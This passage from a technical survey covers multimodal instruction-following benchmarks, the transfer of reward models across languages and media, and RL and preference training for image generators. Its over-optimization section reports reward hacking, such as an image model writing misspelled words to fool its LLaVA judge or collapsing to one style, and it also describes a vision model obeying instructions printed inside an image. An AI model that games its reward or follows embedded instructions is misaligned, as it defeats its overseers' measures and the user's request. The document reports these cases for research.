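He, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, make a similar criticism of MM-IFEval itself. They removed the picture and found that some of a model's answers contradicted it but still passed. Their benchmark, VC-IFEval, therefore uses 300 tasks whose constraints depend on what the picture shows. For example, a user might ask the model to describe a busy street but cover only what the pedestrians are doing.

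Half of the VC-IFEval score is GPT-4o's judgement of whether the answer meets the constraints. The other half is how often the same model gives a better answer with the picture than without it. A model that met 80% of the constraints but gave a better answer with the picture only 40% of the time would score 60. People agreed with about 90% of the automatic verdicts of each kind, though the researchers checked this on training data rather than on the benchmark.

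| Model and training | VC-IFEval | MM-IFEval | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 57.3 | 54.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B with SFT | 63.0 | 55.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B with DPO | 66.1 | 55.8 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 50.1 | 50.2 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B with SFT | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B with DPO | 60.2 | 52.1 | 54.0 |

These are the best results so far for preference training on image-based instructions. SFT and DPO used the same 10,000 good answers, written by a 32B version of Qwen2.5-VL, so DPO's additional gain probably comes from the contrast with rejected answers. The trained 7B model scored almost as high as the 32B model, which scored 67.3. The preference labels did not come from people, but people who checked a sample agreed with 80% of them.

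The results depended heavily on how He and colleagues produced the rejected answers. After DPO, Qwen2.5-VL's score reached 68.8 when a model wrote those answers from the picture but without any of the constraints, and only 59.3 when it wrote them without the picture. So even on a benchmark designed around pictures, learning to respect the constraints helped more than learning to use the picture. The published scores combine both halves of the evaluation, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better use of the picture.

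Pictures can also contain instructions of their own, which creates a problem that text-only tests can't measure. Xiao and colleagues made pictures of printed tasks and asked models to transcribe the text. One picture contained a request to classify a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral, and Qwen3-VL replied "Negative" instead of copying out the request. After training that included similar examples, it transcribed the text correctly. The training rewarded an answer only if it differed from the printed text by less than 10%, measured by the number of single-character edits. A program can rarely check whether a model used the picture and followed the user's instruction, and it can do so here only because the correct answer is already written in the picture.

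## Tests of whether reward models carry over to other languages and media

A reward model trained on judgements of English text would save a lot of labelling if it also worked for Turkish summaries, answers about photographs or sound recordings. Reward models carry over well between languages and, once training includes some image data, from text to answers about images. However, they carry over poorly between written answers and generated pictures.

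### From one language to another

Carrying a reward model over to another language is the easiest case, because its input still contains all the information needed to judge an answer. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages and on human comparisons of chatbot replies in three. They then used each reward model to improve an SFT model in a different language. For example, a reward model trained on ratings of German summaries would choose the best of several Spanish ones. The underlying models had already learned all these languages in pretraining.

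For the best language pairing, native or advanced speakers preferred the results to the SFT model's outputs more than 70% of the time. Across all 30 pairings of different languages, summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling beat the SFT model's 58.8% of the time, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the judge. The researchers also translated the ratings into the target language and trained a new reward model on them, which gave a 57.5% win rate.

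A reward model trained on another language sometimes worked better than one trained on the same language as the policy. Wu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch limits over-optimization. For example, a reward model trained on English might overrate summaries that contain a certain English word. An English policy can learn to use that word, but a Spanish policy will hardly ever write it. To test this explanation, they predicted the reward models' scores from the words in each summary alone. The words explained 65% of the variation when the reward model and the summary shared a language, and 63% when they did not. The difference fits the explanation but is too small to support it strongly.

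Demonstrations were harder to transfer between languages. When the researchers replaced the target language's SFT data with machine translations, best-of-n results got much worse, largely because the translated datasets had a different style. Results from reinforcement learning, which depends more on the reward model, declined little except in runs that collapsed.

### Nine tasks in one benchmark

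*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,725 human-labelled pairs of outputs covering nine tasks. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and annotators decided which output met it better or whether the two tied. In one pair, the user asks what superposition means in quantum physics. One answer describes a combination of eigenstates, and the other describes a coin spinning in the air. The first is better if the criterion is the use of formal definitions, and the second is better if it is suitability for readers without a technical background. A reward model that has learned only a general preference can't judge the pair correctly under both criteria.

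The table shows how often models chose the annotators' answer. The averages cover 35 models, but only six of them could take audio.

| Task | Pairs | GPT-4o, ties allowed (%) | Average, ties allowed (%) | Average, ties excluded (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text answers | 417 | 78.2 | 67.3 | 78.4 |
| Answers about images | 528 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 68.6 |
| Answers about videos | 443 | 69.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
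| Answers about audio | 357 | 62.8 | 59.7 | 66.4 |
| Generated images | 509 | 59.3 | 55.3 | 64.6 |
| Generated videos | 529 | 65.0 | 55.6 | 66.6 |
| Generated audio | 411 | 44.5 | 34.8 | 52.6 |
| Generated 3D objects | 302 | 70.9 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Edited images | 229 | 69.9 | 48.6 | 58.1 |

With ties allowed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 66.5%, but its average leaves out both audio tasks. On the other seven tasks, GPT-4o averaged 67.8%. Jin and colleagues report that the largest gap between tasks is 28 points, but the highest and lowest task averages in their results are 33 points apart.

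Generated audio was the hardest task for nearly every model. With ties excluded, the six models averaged 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored even lower with ties allowed. The published percentages imply that only about 15 of the 411 pairs were ties, so the models must have lost many points by declaring ties where the annotators had a preference. Picking a clip at random every time would have scored about 48% with ties allowed.

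The averages for 3D objects and edited images are also low, but GPT-4o scored about 70% on both, so those tasks are mainly a problem for weaker models. Models that did well on text answers also tended to do well on answers about images (a correlation of 0.91) and videos (0.82), but their text scores were almost unrelated to their scores on generated videos (0.09).

### Audio without audio preferences

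Jin and colleagues also trained a reward model, starting from MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model that accepts text, images, video and audio. They used 317,000 preference pairs covering text answers, answers about images, generated images and generated videos, but no audio. They froze the audio encoder, so any improvement on audio must come from what the model learned about judging other media.

With ties allowed, the model's score after training rose from 21.9% to 64.0% on generated audio and from 60.5% to 70.6% on answers about audio. Most of the first gain comes from how ties were handled. The original model had to declare ties itself. For the trained model, the researchers used whichever tie threshold gave the highest accuracy on the test, and the percentages suggest that this threshold never produced a tie.

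An earlier version of *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also gives scores with ties excluded, which are a fairer comparison. With ties excluded, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 66.4% on generated audio and from 69.8% to 75.4% on answers about audio. The gain on generated audio is good evidence of some transfer, although all the clips came from a single audio generator, Tango. The gain on answers about audio is only about 19 pairs and could be partly due to chance.

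### Written answers and generated pictures

Training a separate version of the reward model on each kind of pair showed which preferences carried over. The scores allow ties, and the researchers set the threshold for a tie the same way for every version.

| Training pairs | Text answers | Answers about images | Answers about audio | Generated images | Generated videos | Generated audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
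| Text answers (74,000) | 74.3 | 54.7 | 69.7 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 56.0 |
| Answers about images (161,000) | 74.5 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 41.5 | 48.8 | 61.3 |
| Generated images and videos (82,000) | 52.3 | 45.8 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 64.8 | 56.9 |
| All of these | 75.3 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 58.4 | 64.1 | 64.0 |

How well the reward model carried over depended more on whether the output was text or an image than on whether the input included an image. Training on comparisons of answers about images worked as well for judging text answers as training on text comparisons. Training on comparisons of generated images left the model 22 points behind on text, and training on text comparisons left it about 14 points behind on generated images. This is probably because clear and complete answers have much in common whatever their subject, while the quality of an image depends on features that never appear in text.

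PickScore, a reward model made for image generators, fits this pattern. With ties excluded, it chose the better generated video 76% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (73%), but it chose the better text answer only 49% of the time.

### Text preferences help with images, but not the reverse

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained reward models from Qwen2.5-VL 7B on eleven preference datasets, some with images and others with only text. The table gives accuracy for six of them on MM-RLHF, a general test of answers about images; on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench; and on RewardBench, which is text only.

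| Training dataset | Pairs | MM-RLHF | Image hallucination | RewardBench (text) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 83,000 | 72.4 | 92.4 | 71.4 |
| MMPR (images) | 2 million | 64.1 | 95.5 | 69.9 |
| R1-Reward data (images) | 200,000 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Ultra-Hard (text) | 63,000 | 82.3 | 62.6 | 84.0 |
| Tülu 3 (text) | 65,000 | 78.8 | 60.4 | 79.9 |
| OLMo 2 (text) | 378,000 | 80.0 | 57.6 | 81.6 |

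On the general test, models trained on any of the three text datasets judged answers about images better than models trained on RLAIF-V or MMPR. Models trained on the R1-Reward data did even better, but that data includes comparisons from the project that created the test. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of text data to its many examples about safety and mathematics.

This transfer was limited on the hallucination tests, where reward models trained on text chose the accurate answer only about 60% of the time, even though they received the picture. They had learned to recognize a good answer but not to check it against the image. Adding comparisons about images to the training doesn't guarantee that a model learns to check answers against them either. The mDPO experiments showed that training on such comparisons can leave the pictures largely unused.

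To test transfer in the other direction, the researchers trained one reward model on four text datasets and another on the same four plus three image datasets. Adding the image data did not improve performance on text. A text-only Qwen model trained on the same text comparisons did better than both. The researchers therefore recommend separate reward models for requests with and without images. But image comparisons outnumbered text ones by about four to one in the mixture, so a different balance might have helped.

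*Omni-Reward* supports a narrower version of this conclusion. Its reward model learned to judge text well from comparisons about images alone, but adding comparisons from all the other media to the text comparisons raised the text score by only one point, or about four more pairs judged correctly. Image preferences can evidently help a model judge text, but they seem to add little when it already has plenty of text preferences.

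### Training on text first

Text comparisons are much more plentiful than comparisons about images, so developers can train a reward model on text first and on images later. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *RoVRM*, did this in three phases, starting from LLaVA 1.5 7B:

1. **Text.** The reward model learned from about 20,000 comparisons of ordinary text answers.
2. **Captions.** It learned from about 10,000 comparisons of answers about images, with a written caption in place of each image.
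3. **Images.** It learned from comparisons that included the images themselves.

In the caption phase, the model adapts to questions about pictures while its input is still text, so it doesn't have to adapt to the questions and the pictures at the same time. The researchers also selected text comparisons that affected the model's parameters in a similar way to the data in the next phase.

The reward model was tested by using it to improve LLaVA 1.5 7B, either by choosing the best of eight answers or through reinforcement learning. The AMBER columns give the percentage of answers that contain hallucinations.

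| Reward model | LLaVA-Bench, best of eight | LLaVA-Bench, reinforcement learning | AMBER, best of eight | AMBER, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7 | 66.7 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Images only | 73.6 | 72.8 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| All three phases | 82.0 | 78.3 | 23.9 | 23.4 |
| Without the text phase | 71.3 | 73.0 | 26.7 | 35.0 |
| Without the caption phase | 78.0 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 28.2 |

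Leaving out the text phase hurt results the most in every column. After reinforcement learning, human evaluators preferred answers from the model trained with the full method in 69 of 159 comparisons, and answers from the model trained with the image-only reward model in 38. The other 52 were ties.

A reward model trained first on text preferences and then on 5,000 image comparisons gave results comparable to one trained on 83,000 image comparisons without the text training. A reward model trained on no image comparisons did worse, especially when used in reinforcement learning. Text preferences can therefore replace a large share of the image data but not all of it. The main text and image datasets, UltraFeedback and RLAIF-V, contain AI feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well human preferences transfer from text to images.

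Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, extended the idea to a reward model that writes out its reasoning before naming the better answer. Such a model can be trained with verifiable rewards, because a program can compare its choice with the stored label. They trained InternVL3.5 8B on 400,000 text comparisons, then on 20,000 comparisons with captions, and finally on 20,000 with images or videos. Between the last two stages, the model learned to reproduce its caption-based reasoning when given the picture instead of the caption.

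On VL-RewardBench, this raised accuracy from 66.6% for a reward model trained only on the image and video comparisons to 75.9%. Removing the text stage lowered it to 68.8%, while removing the final stage lowered it to 72.6%. The first comparison somewhat overstates the role of text preferences because it also removed a warm-up on 40,000 examples of written reasoning. It also left the model with far less training overall, so some of the drop may be unrelated to text.

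The text stage helped most with general questions about images. Removing it lowered the score by 12.7 points on those questions, 4.8 on hallucination and 4.0 on reasoning. As in *BaseReward*, text preferences were more useful for judging general quality than for checking an answer against a picture.

*MSRL* also reports VL-RewardBench scores for newer general-purpose models. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 73.4% across the benchmark's three parts, and GPT-5 mini averaged 70.9%. The 7B BaseReward model from 2025 averaged 80.9%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.7% on reasoning but 54.6% on general questions. These scores suggest that a more capable model doesn't necessarily predict people's preferences better, although Google has since released stronger models.

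### How often raters agree

If people agree less about audio than about text, a reward model for audio will have a lower maximum accuracy, and a low score may reflect that disagreement rather than a flaw in the model. The available figures don't show whether people agree less about audio. Wu and colleagues cite agreement of 63% for English summaries and 67% for Spanish ones, close to the rates in the Anthropic and AlpacaFarm studies and below InstructGPT's 73%. Jin and colleagues report a single figure for all nine tasks, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70.

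Alpha is not a percentage of agreement. It corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $D$ is the rate of disagreement. With two equally common choices, chance alone produces 50% disagreement. Raters who agree 73% of the time then have an alpha of about $1 - 0.27/0.50 = 0.46$, and an alpha of 0.70 corresponds to about 85% agreement. The conversion is only approximate for *Omni-Reward*, because its annotators could also choose a tie.

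Even after conversion, the higher figure doesn't mean that people agree more about pictures and sound than about text. The annotators in *Omni-Reward* were three of its authors, all doctoral students in computer science, and they judged each pair by a written criterion, while InstructGPT's labelers had to weigh many qualities at once. *Omni-Reward* also removed 23% of the examples because the criteria were too vague or too narrow, and another 15% because the annotators could not agree. A fair comparison would have the same people judge text, images and audio under the same instructions and keep the pairs they disagreed about.

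### Accuracy on pairs and usefulness in training

A reward model that picks the better of two stored answers may still work poorly in training. During reinforcement learning, it has to rank many similar answers from one policy, and the sizes of the score differences matter as well as the ranking. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs also doesn't measure how prone the reward model is to over-optimization. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model had to predict ratings reasonably well in the new language to be useful there, but its accuracy didn't fully explain how much the trained models improved.

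Zhang and colleagues measured both for two reward models: BaseReward, which outputs a score directly, and R1-Reward, which writes out its reasoning and chooses between two answers. They used each to train Qwen2.5-VL 3B with GRPO. They also tried a verifiable reward of 1 when the answer exactly matched the known one, and a combination that used BaseReward's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, when it did not.

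| Reward in training | Reward model's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench | Reward model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench | WildVision (conversation) | LLaVA-Bench | MathVista (mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 48.4 | 82.3 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 82.2 | 71.9 | 51.4 | 82.7 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 72.8 | 82.2 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 60.9 |
| Exact match | | | 46.4 | 80.3 | 63.1 |
| Exact match and BaseReward | | | 54.0 | 85.0 | 64.3 |

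R1-Reward scored more than nine points higher than BaseReward on Multimodal RewardBench, but training with BaseReward produced the better policy on seven of the nine measures in the full results (the paper's text says all nine). BaseReward also scored higher on VL-RewardBench, so that benchmark would have been the better guide to choosing between the two. The experiment can't show which benchmark is more reliable in general, because it compared only two reward models and most of the differences between the policies were small.

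The exact-match rule improved results on mathematics but worsened them on conversation. Combining the rule with BaseReward gave the best results on mathematics and LLaVA-Bench and tied for the best on WildVision. These tests cover general quality, perception and reasoning, but not explicit constraints such as a word limit, so they don't show whether a better reward model for images also makes a policy follow instructions more exactly.

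## Experiments with models that generate images, video and speech

PPO and DPO both need the probability that a policy assigns to its own output. A language model provides this directly, as the product of the answer's token probabilities. Most image models can't provide it, so researchers had to change the algorithms to train them on preferences. The changed algorithms raise scores, sometimes by a lot, but most of the evidence comes from automatic measures and little from human raters.

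### Why image models need a different procedure

A diffusion model starts from random noise $x_T$ and removes some of it at each of $T$ steps, often 40 or 50, until it reaches a finished image $x_0$. Many paths lead to the same image, so the probability of the image for a prompt $c$ is an integral over all of them:

$$p(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}.$$

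Nobody can compute this exactly for a real image model. But each factor in the product is the probability of a single step, which has an exact formula because the network predicts a mean $\mu$ for the next, slightly cleaner image and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size $\sigma_t$.

### Treating each step as an action

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm called DDPO on this fact. It treats each noise-removal step as an action, much as RLHF treats each token of an answer, and gives one reward for the finished image. The update follows

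$$r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c),$$

with the reward measured relative to the average for that prompt. Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one value in the image and the added noise turns it into 0.53. If the finished image scores above average, the update moves the prediction towards 0.53. If the image scores below average, the update moves the prediction away.

One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model, on several rewards. One reward was a predictor of aesthetic quality fitted to 176,000 human ratings. Another used AI feedback, with LLaVA describing each image and a program measuring how closely the description matched the prompt. The prompts for this reward combined 45 animals with three activities. The original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given it nothing to learn from.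 After training on all the prompts together, it improved on this one. Sample images suggest that it also improved on new activities, such as taking an exam.

DDPO has no KL penalty. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, wanted one, but the KL divergence between two models' finished images involves the same impossible integral. They proved that the sum of the divergences at each step is an upper bound on it:

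$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

The right-hand side is easy to compute, since it only compares the two networks' predictions. But it can be too large, because it penalizes a policy that produces the same images as the reference model through different intermediate steps. Fan and colleagues report that DPOK generally beat supervised fine-tuning on both prompt match and image quality.

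Many newer image models use flow matching, in which the starting noise completely determines the image. The steps contain no randomness, which leaves reinforcement learning with no step probabilities to adjust and few alternatives to explore. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, put randomness back. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) writes the modified step as

$$x^{\text{random}} = x^{\text{fixed}} - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\,\epsilon,$$

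where $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the current image and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. The sampler removes a little more of the old noise than usual and adds new noise in its place. The sizes of the two changes keep the overall distribution of images the same at every step. GRPO can then compare a group of images for the same prompt, as it does with text. Liu and colleagues also found that 10 steps per image were enough during training, instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. *Neighbor GRPO* proposes a way to avoid the conversion altogether.

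### Replacing the probability with a bound

Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, adapts DPO to diffusion models and needs no sampling during training. It uses the standard training task for these models, in which the network learns to predict noise added to an existing image. The prediction error gives a lower bound on the image's log-probability, and the bound rises as the error falls.

Write $\Delta(x)$ for the trained model's squared error on image $x$ minus the reference model's error. Diffusion-DPO uses these differences in place of DPO's log-ratios:

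$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(B\,[\Delta(x_l) - \Delta(x_w)]\big),$$

where $x_w$ is the preferred image, $x_l$ the rejected one and $B$ a positive constant. Suppose $B = 1000$, the error on the preferred image has fallen by 0.001 and the error on the rejected one has risen by 0.002. The bracket is 0.003, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is $\sigma(3) = 0.95$, and the loss is 0.05.

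The loss would be the same if the two errors had risen by 0.002 and 0.005. The model would then have become worse at producing both images, including the one people preferred. DPO similarly tends to make preferred answers less probable in language models. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that as Diffusion-DPO training continues, the error on preferred images can keep rising while the gap between the two errors widens, and the images become increasingly distorted and oversaturated.

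### ImageReward

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the first general reward model for generated images. For each of 8,878 prompts from real users, trained annotators rated four to nine images for their match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them by overall preference. The researchers trained the reward model on the resulting 136,892 comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as for text.

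ImageReward chose the annotators' preferred image 65.1% of the time on held-out prompts. CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image fits a text, did so 54.8% of the time. In a separate check on 40 prompts, ImageReward's choices matched those of individual annotators 65.3% of the time, the same rate at which the annotators agreed with one another.

Xu and colleagues trained an image model on these scores by passing the gradient of the reward through the image into the network that made it. This works because pixel values, unlike text, vary smoothly, and it doesn't require the image's probability. Their method, ReFL, stops at a random step among the last ten of 40 denoising steps, predicts the finished image from there, and adjusts the model to raise its score. They chose late steps because the scores of good and bad images were hard to tell apart before about step 30.

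People then ranked images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from several versions of it trained with ImageReward. The table gives each version's win rate against the original on 466 prompts from real users.

| Training method | Human win rate against the original (%) |
| --- | --- |
| ReFL | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered data | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning with each example weighted by reward | 39.5 |
| RAFT (fine-tuning on the model's own best-scoring images), one round | 49.9 |
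| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9 |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0 |

ReFL's 58.8% is a modest gain, well below the 73% that InstructGPT scored against its SFT model. The raters may also not have been independent, since the paper describes this evaluation as consistent with an earlier one in which the researchers did the ranking.

A single ranking also combines how good an image looks with how well it shows what the prompt asked for, and only the second is instruction following. The annotators had rated prompt match separately, but ImageReward learned from the overall ranking, and so did the image models trained with it.

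### Looking better and matching the prompt

Later retests of Diffusion-DPO measure the two outcomes with separate models. Its training data is usually Pick-a-Pic v2, a public collection of people's choices between generated images, with 851,293 pairs for about 59,000 prompts. *ToPO* (2026) compares the original and trained versions of two Stable Diffusion models on 500 other prompts from the same collection.

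| Model | ImageReward (overall preference) | Aesthetic score (looks) | CLIP score (prompt match) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.074 | 5.325 | 27.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO | 0.250 | 5.336 | 27.60 |
| SDXL | 0.744 | 5.359 | 28.41 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 0.934 | 5.365 | 29.02 |

Predicted preference and prompt match both rose, while the aesthetic score hardly moved. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports the same pattern for SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with the CLIP score rising from 0.361 to 0.372 and the aesthetic score staying at 5.99. These results suggest that training on human preferences made the models somewhat better at following prompts. But CLIP is a crude measure, with 54.8% accuracy in the ImageReward test, and the aesthetic predictor gives its highest scores mostly to artwork,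 so it may miss improvements such as fewer deformed hands.

Imitating better images can explain some of the gain. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports that plain fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic's images improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 about as much as its own preference method, but made SDXL worse. Its explanation is that the images came from better models than Stable Diffusion 1.5, while SDXL could already make better images than these. The 2025 comparison found that fine-tuning SDXL this way slightly raised predicted preference, so the harm may depend on the settings.

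The age of the Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset is a growing problem because comparisons between weak images teach a reward model little about strong ones. Anthropic found the same problem with chatbot replies. *Linear-DPO* (2026) still describes the dataset as standard and notes that its images came from early models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

These retests include few human judgements. The 2025 comparison reports a user study in which its own method beat the alternatives on all three questions. That supports the newer method, but it doesn't establish how much people prefer Diffusion-DPO's images to the original model's, or why.

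### Counting, colour and position

GenEval tests much more directly whether an image matches its prompt. Its prompts describe scenes such as four giraffes, a bench to the left of a bear, or a red orange and a purple broccoli. An object detector finds the objects in the image and a program checks their number, colour and position, which makes GenEval the closest equivalent to IFEval in image generation.

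Liu and colleagues used these checks as a verifiable reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For counting, the reward is $1 - |N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{asked}}|/N_{\text{asked}}$, so an image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. For colour and position, part of the reward is for the right number of objects and the rest is for the right colour or arrangement. The overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. Counting rose from 0.50 to 0.95, colours from 0.81 to 0.92 and position from 0.24 to 0.99.

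The test prompts use the same templates as the training prompts but did not appear in training. The skills also carried over to requests less like those in training. A model trained on two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a broader benchmark with different objects and relationships, the score for two-dimensional spatial arrangements rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the score for numbers from 0.59 to 0.68, while the texture score fell slightly.

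In a second experiment, the reward was the share of characters that the model rendered correctly when asked for a sign with a given text. Accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

None of these gains came from human preferences. A third experiment did use PickScore, a reward model fitted to human choices between images, and raised PickScore's own rating from 21.7 to 23.3. The researchers report no GenEval results for the image model trained this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on preferences improves counting or position. Language models learned exact constraints well from program checks but poorly from preferences. The image results fit this pattern, but they don't test whether preferences work poorly for exact constraints in images.

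### Better selection or a new ability

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, examined how much of Flow-GRPO's improvement the original model could produce with more attempts. They generated 32 images for each of the 553 GenEval prompts and used a stricter rule that requires the exact number of objects.

| Skill | Original, one attempt (%) | Original, at least once in 32 attempts (%) | After Flow-GRPO, one attempt (%) |
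| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One object | 84 | 100 | 98 |
| Two objects | 50 | 99 | 95 |
| Counting | 55 | 99 | 94 |
| Colours | 71 | 96 | 89 |
| Colours on the right objects | 37 | 90 | 79 |
| Position | 16 | 69 | 94 |

For counting, the original model could already produce a correct image for almost every prompt, but only about half the time. Generating one image with the trained model was about as likely to yield a correct one as generating eight with the original. Using the same detector to choose the best of eight images from the original model would have recovered 90% of the gain on the five skills other than position. Best-of-N sampling brought the same sort of improvement in the early summarization experiments.

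On position prompts, by contrast, the original model solved only 89% even with 128 attempts, fewer than the trained model solved with one. The original model had failed all 32 attempts on 31 of these prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", and the trained model succeeded on them 93% of the time. The original model lacked the ability to arrange the objects rather than to draw them. When it did draw both objects for these 31 prompts, it arranged them as requested in only 5% of images.

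Zhang and Liu think the prompts helped one another. If the model generally ignores words like "left of", training on its occasional successes with some prompts changes shared parameters in a way that also fixes the others. The dolphin on a bike may have improved in the same way. Zhang and Liu didn't measure this mechanism directly. In their own smaller training runs, after 78,000 images, the model solved 45% of attempts at previously impossible prompts when it had practised with both objects, and 14% when it had practised with neither. The released Flow-GRPO model reached 78% on the second group, but it had trained for much longer and had practised with those objects. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues held out 20 kinds of object and still raised the position score on them from 0.26 to 0.84, so the skill probably becomes general with enough training.

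Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than select among outputs the model already produces often. However, the evidence comes from one model family and one algorithm. The same detector supplied the training reward and judged the images, and Zhang and Liu had no human evaluation to catch the detector's mistakes.

### What over-optimization looks like in images

When an image model exploits its reward, the problem is often visible in the images. Black and colleagues rewarded a model for drawing a given number of animals, with LLaVA as the judge, and it learned to write the number instead. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", which LLaVA apparently accepted as "six turtles". A reward for images that are hard to compress eventually produced pure noise. A reward for aesthetic quality turned realistic pictures into artistic drawings, which wouldn't suit a user who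 asked for a photograph.

RAFT's results show the same rise and fall seen in language models, here as judged by people. Each round fine-tuned the model on its own best-scoring images, and its win rate against the original model went from 50% to 21% in three rounds. The researchers mainly attribute the decline to overfitting to the reward model, but repeated training on generated images could also have contributed.

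The Flow-GRPO experiments offer the clearest test of the KL penalty. The quality scores below come from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | GenEval score | Image quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval checks | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval checks | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
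| PickScore | No | not reported | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | not reported | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the KL penalty, the model learned to satisfy the detector, but its images became much worse. With the penalty, it reached the same GenEval score and kept nearly all its image quality, although training took longer. In Gao and colleagues' text experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two are not equivalent here, because the penalty largely preserved image quality without lowering the final reward.

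Without the penalty, the model's images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave almost identical results. The PickScore rows look harmless because an average quality score can't detect this loss of variety when each image is fine by itself. PickScore and the quality measures also reward similar things, so they probably share blind spots.

The penalty reduces the loss of variety but does not prevent it. Zhang and Liu found that images for the same prompt were a third less diverse after Flow-GRPO training with the penalty (0.24 instead of 0.36 on their measure). Part of the drop came from the model no longer making such varied mistakes. The drop was largest for position, where the model had settled on one standard layout.

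The penalty can also make a model keep its original interpretation of a prompt when the reward favors another. When asked for "a purple bear", the original model draws a purple toy. The detector labels it a teddy bear and marks it wrong, though a person might have accepted it. The model trained with the penalty keeps drawing toys. The model trained without it draws a purple animal and passes every time, but it gives all its images the same pale background and gets worse at other prompts, such as "a white sandwich".

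Other ways of limiting reward exploitation are cruder. Black and colleagues inspected saved versions of their model by hand and chose the last one before the images deteriorated. ReFL adds ordinary training on captioned images, as InstructGPT added training on pretraining text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their models exploit the reward on some prompts even with a KL penalty.

### Video

Image raters already combine visual quality and prompt match in a single judgment, and video adds motion as a third factor. Suppose a user asks for a dog jumping over a fence. One clip shows a beautiful, sharp dog that barely moves, and another shows the jump with some blur. If raters give only an overall preference and tend to choose the first clip, the model learns to avoid movement, because still scenes contain fewer visible errors. Developers would notice this only if raters scored motion, visual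 quality and prompt match separately.

PickScore was built for still images but did well on generated videos in the Omni-Reward benchmark, so single frames seem to account for many of people's choices between videos. Training with such a reward could improve how a video looks while giving little guidance about whether it shows the requested action, such as a dog jumping.

Flow-GRPO could in principle train video models, many of which also use flow matching, but its experiments cover only images. Liu and colleagues describe three obstacles to using it for video. First, object detectors and trackers could provide rewards for some physical realism, but the researchers expect video to need better reward models. Second, realism, smoothness and coherence can conflict, so their weights in the reward would need careful tuning. Third, generating video takes far more computation than generating images.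 Several of the same researchers had earlier developed Flow-DPO in work on human feedback for video. Flow-GRPO outperformed it by a wide margin in their comparison on images, but this is weak evidence about how the two methods would compare on motion.

### Speech output

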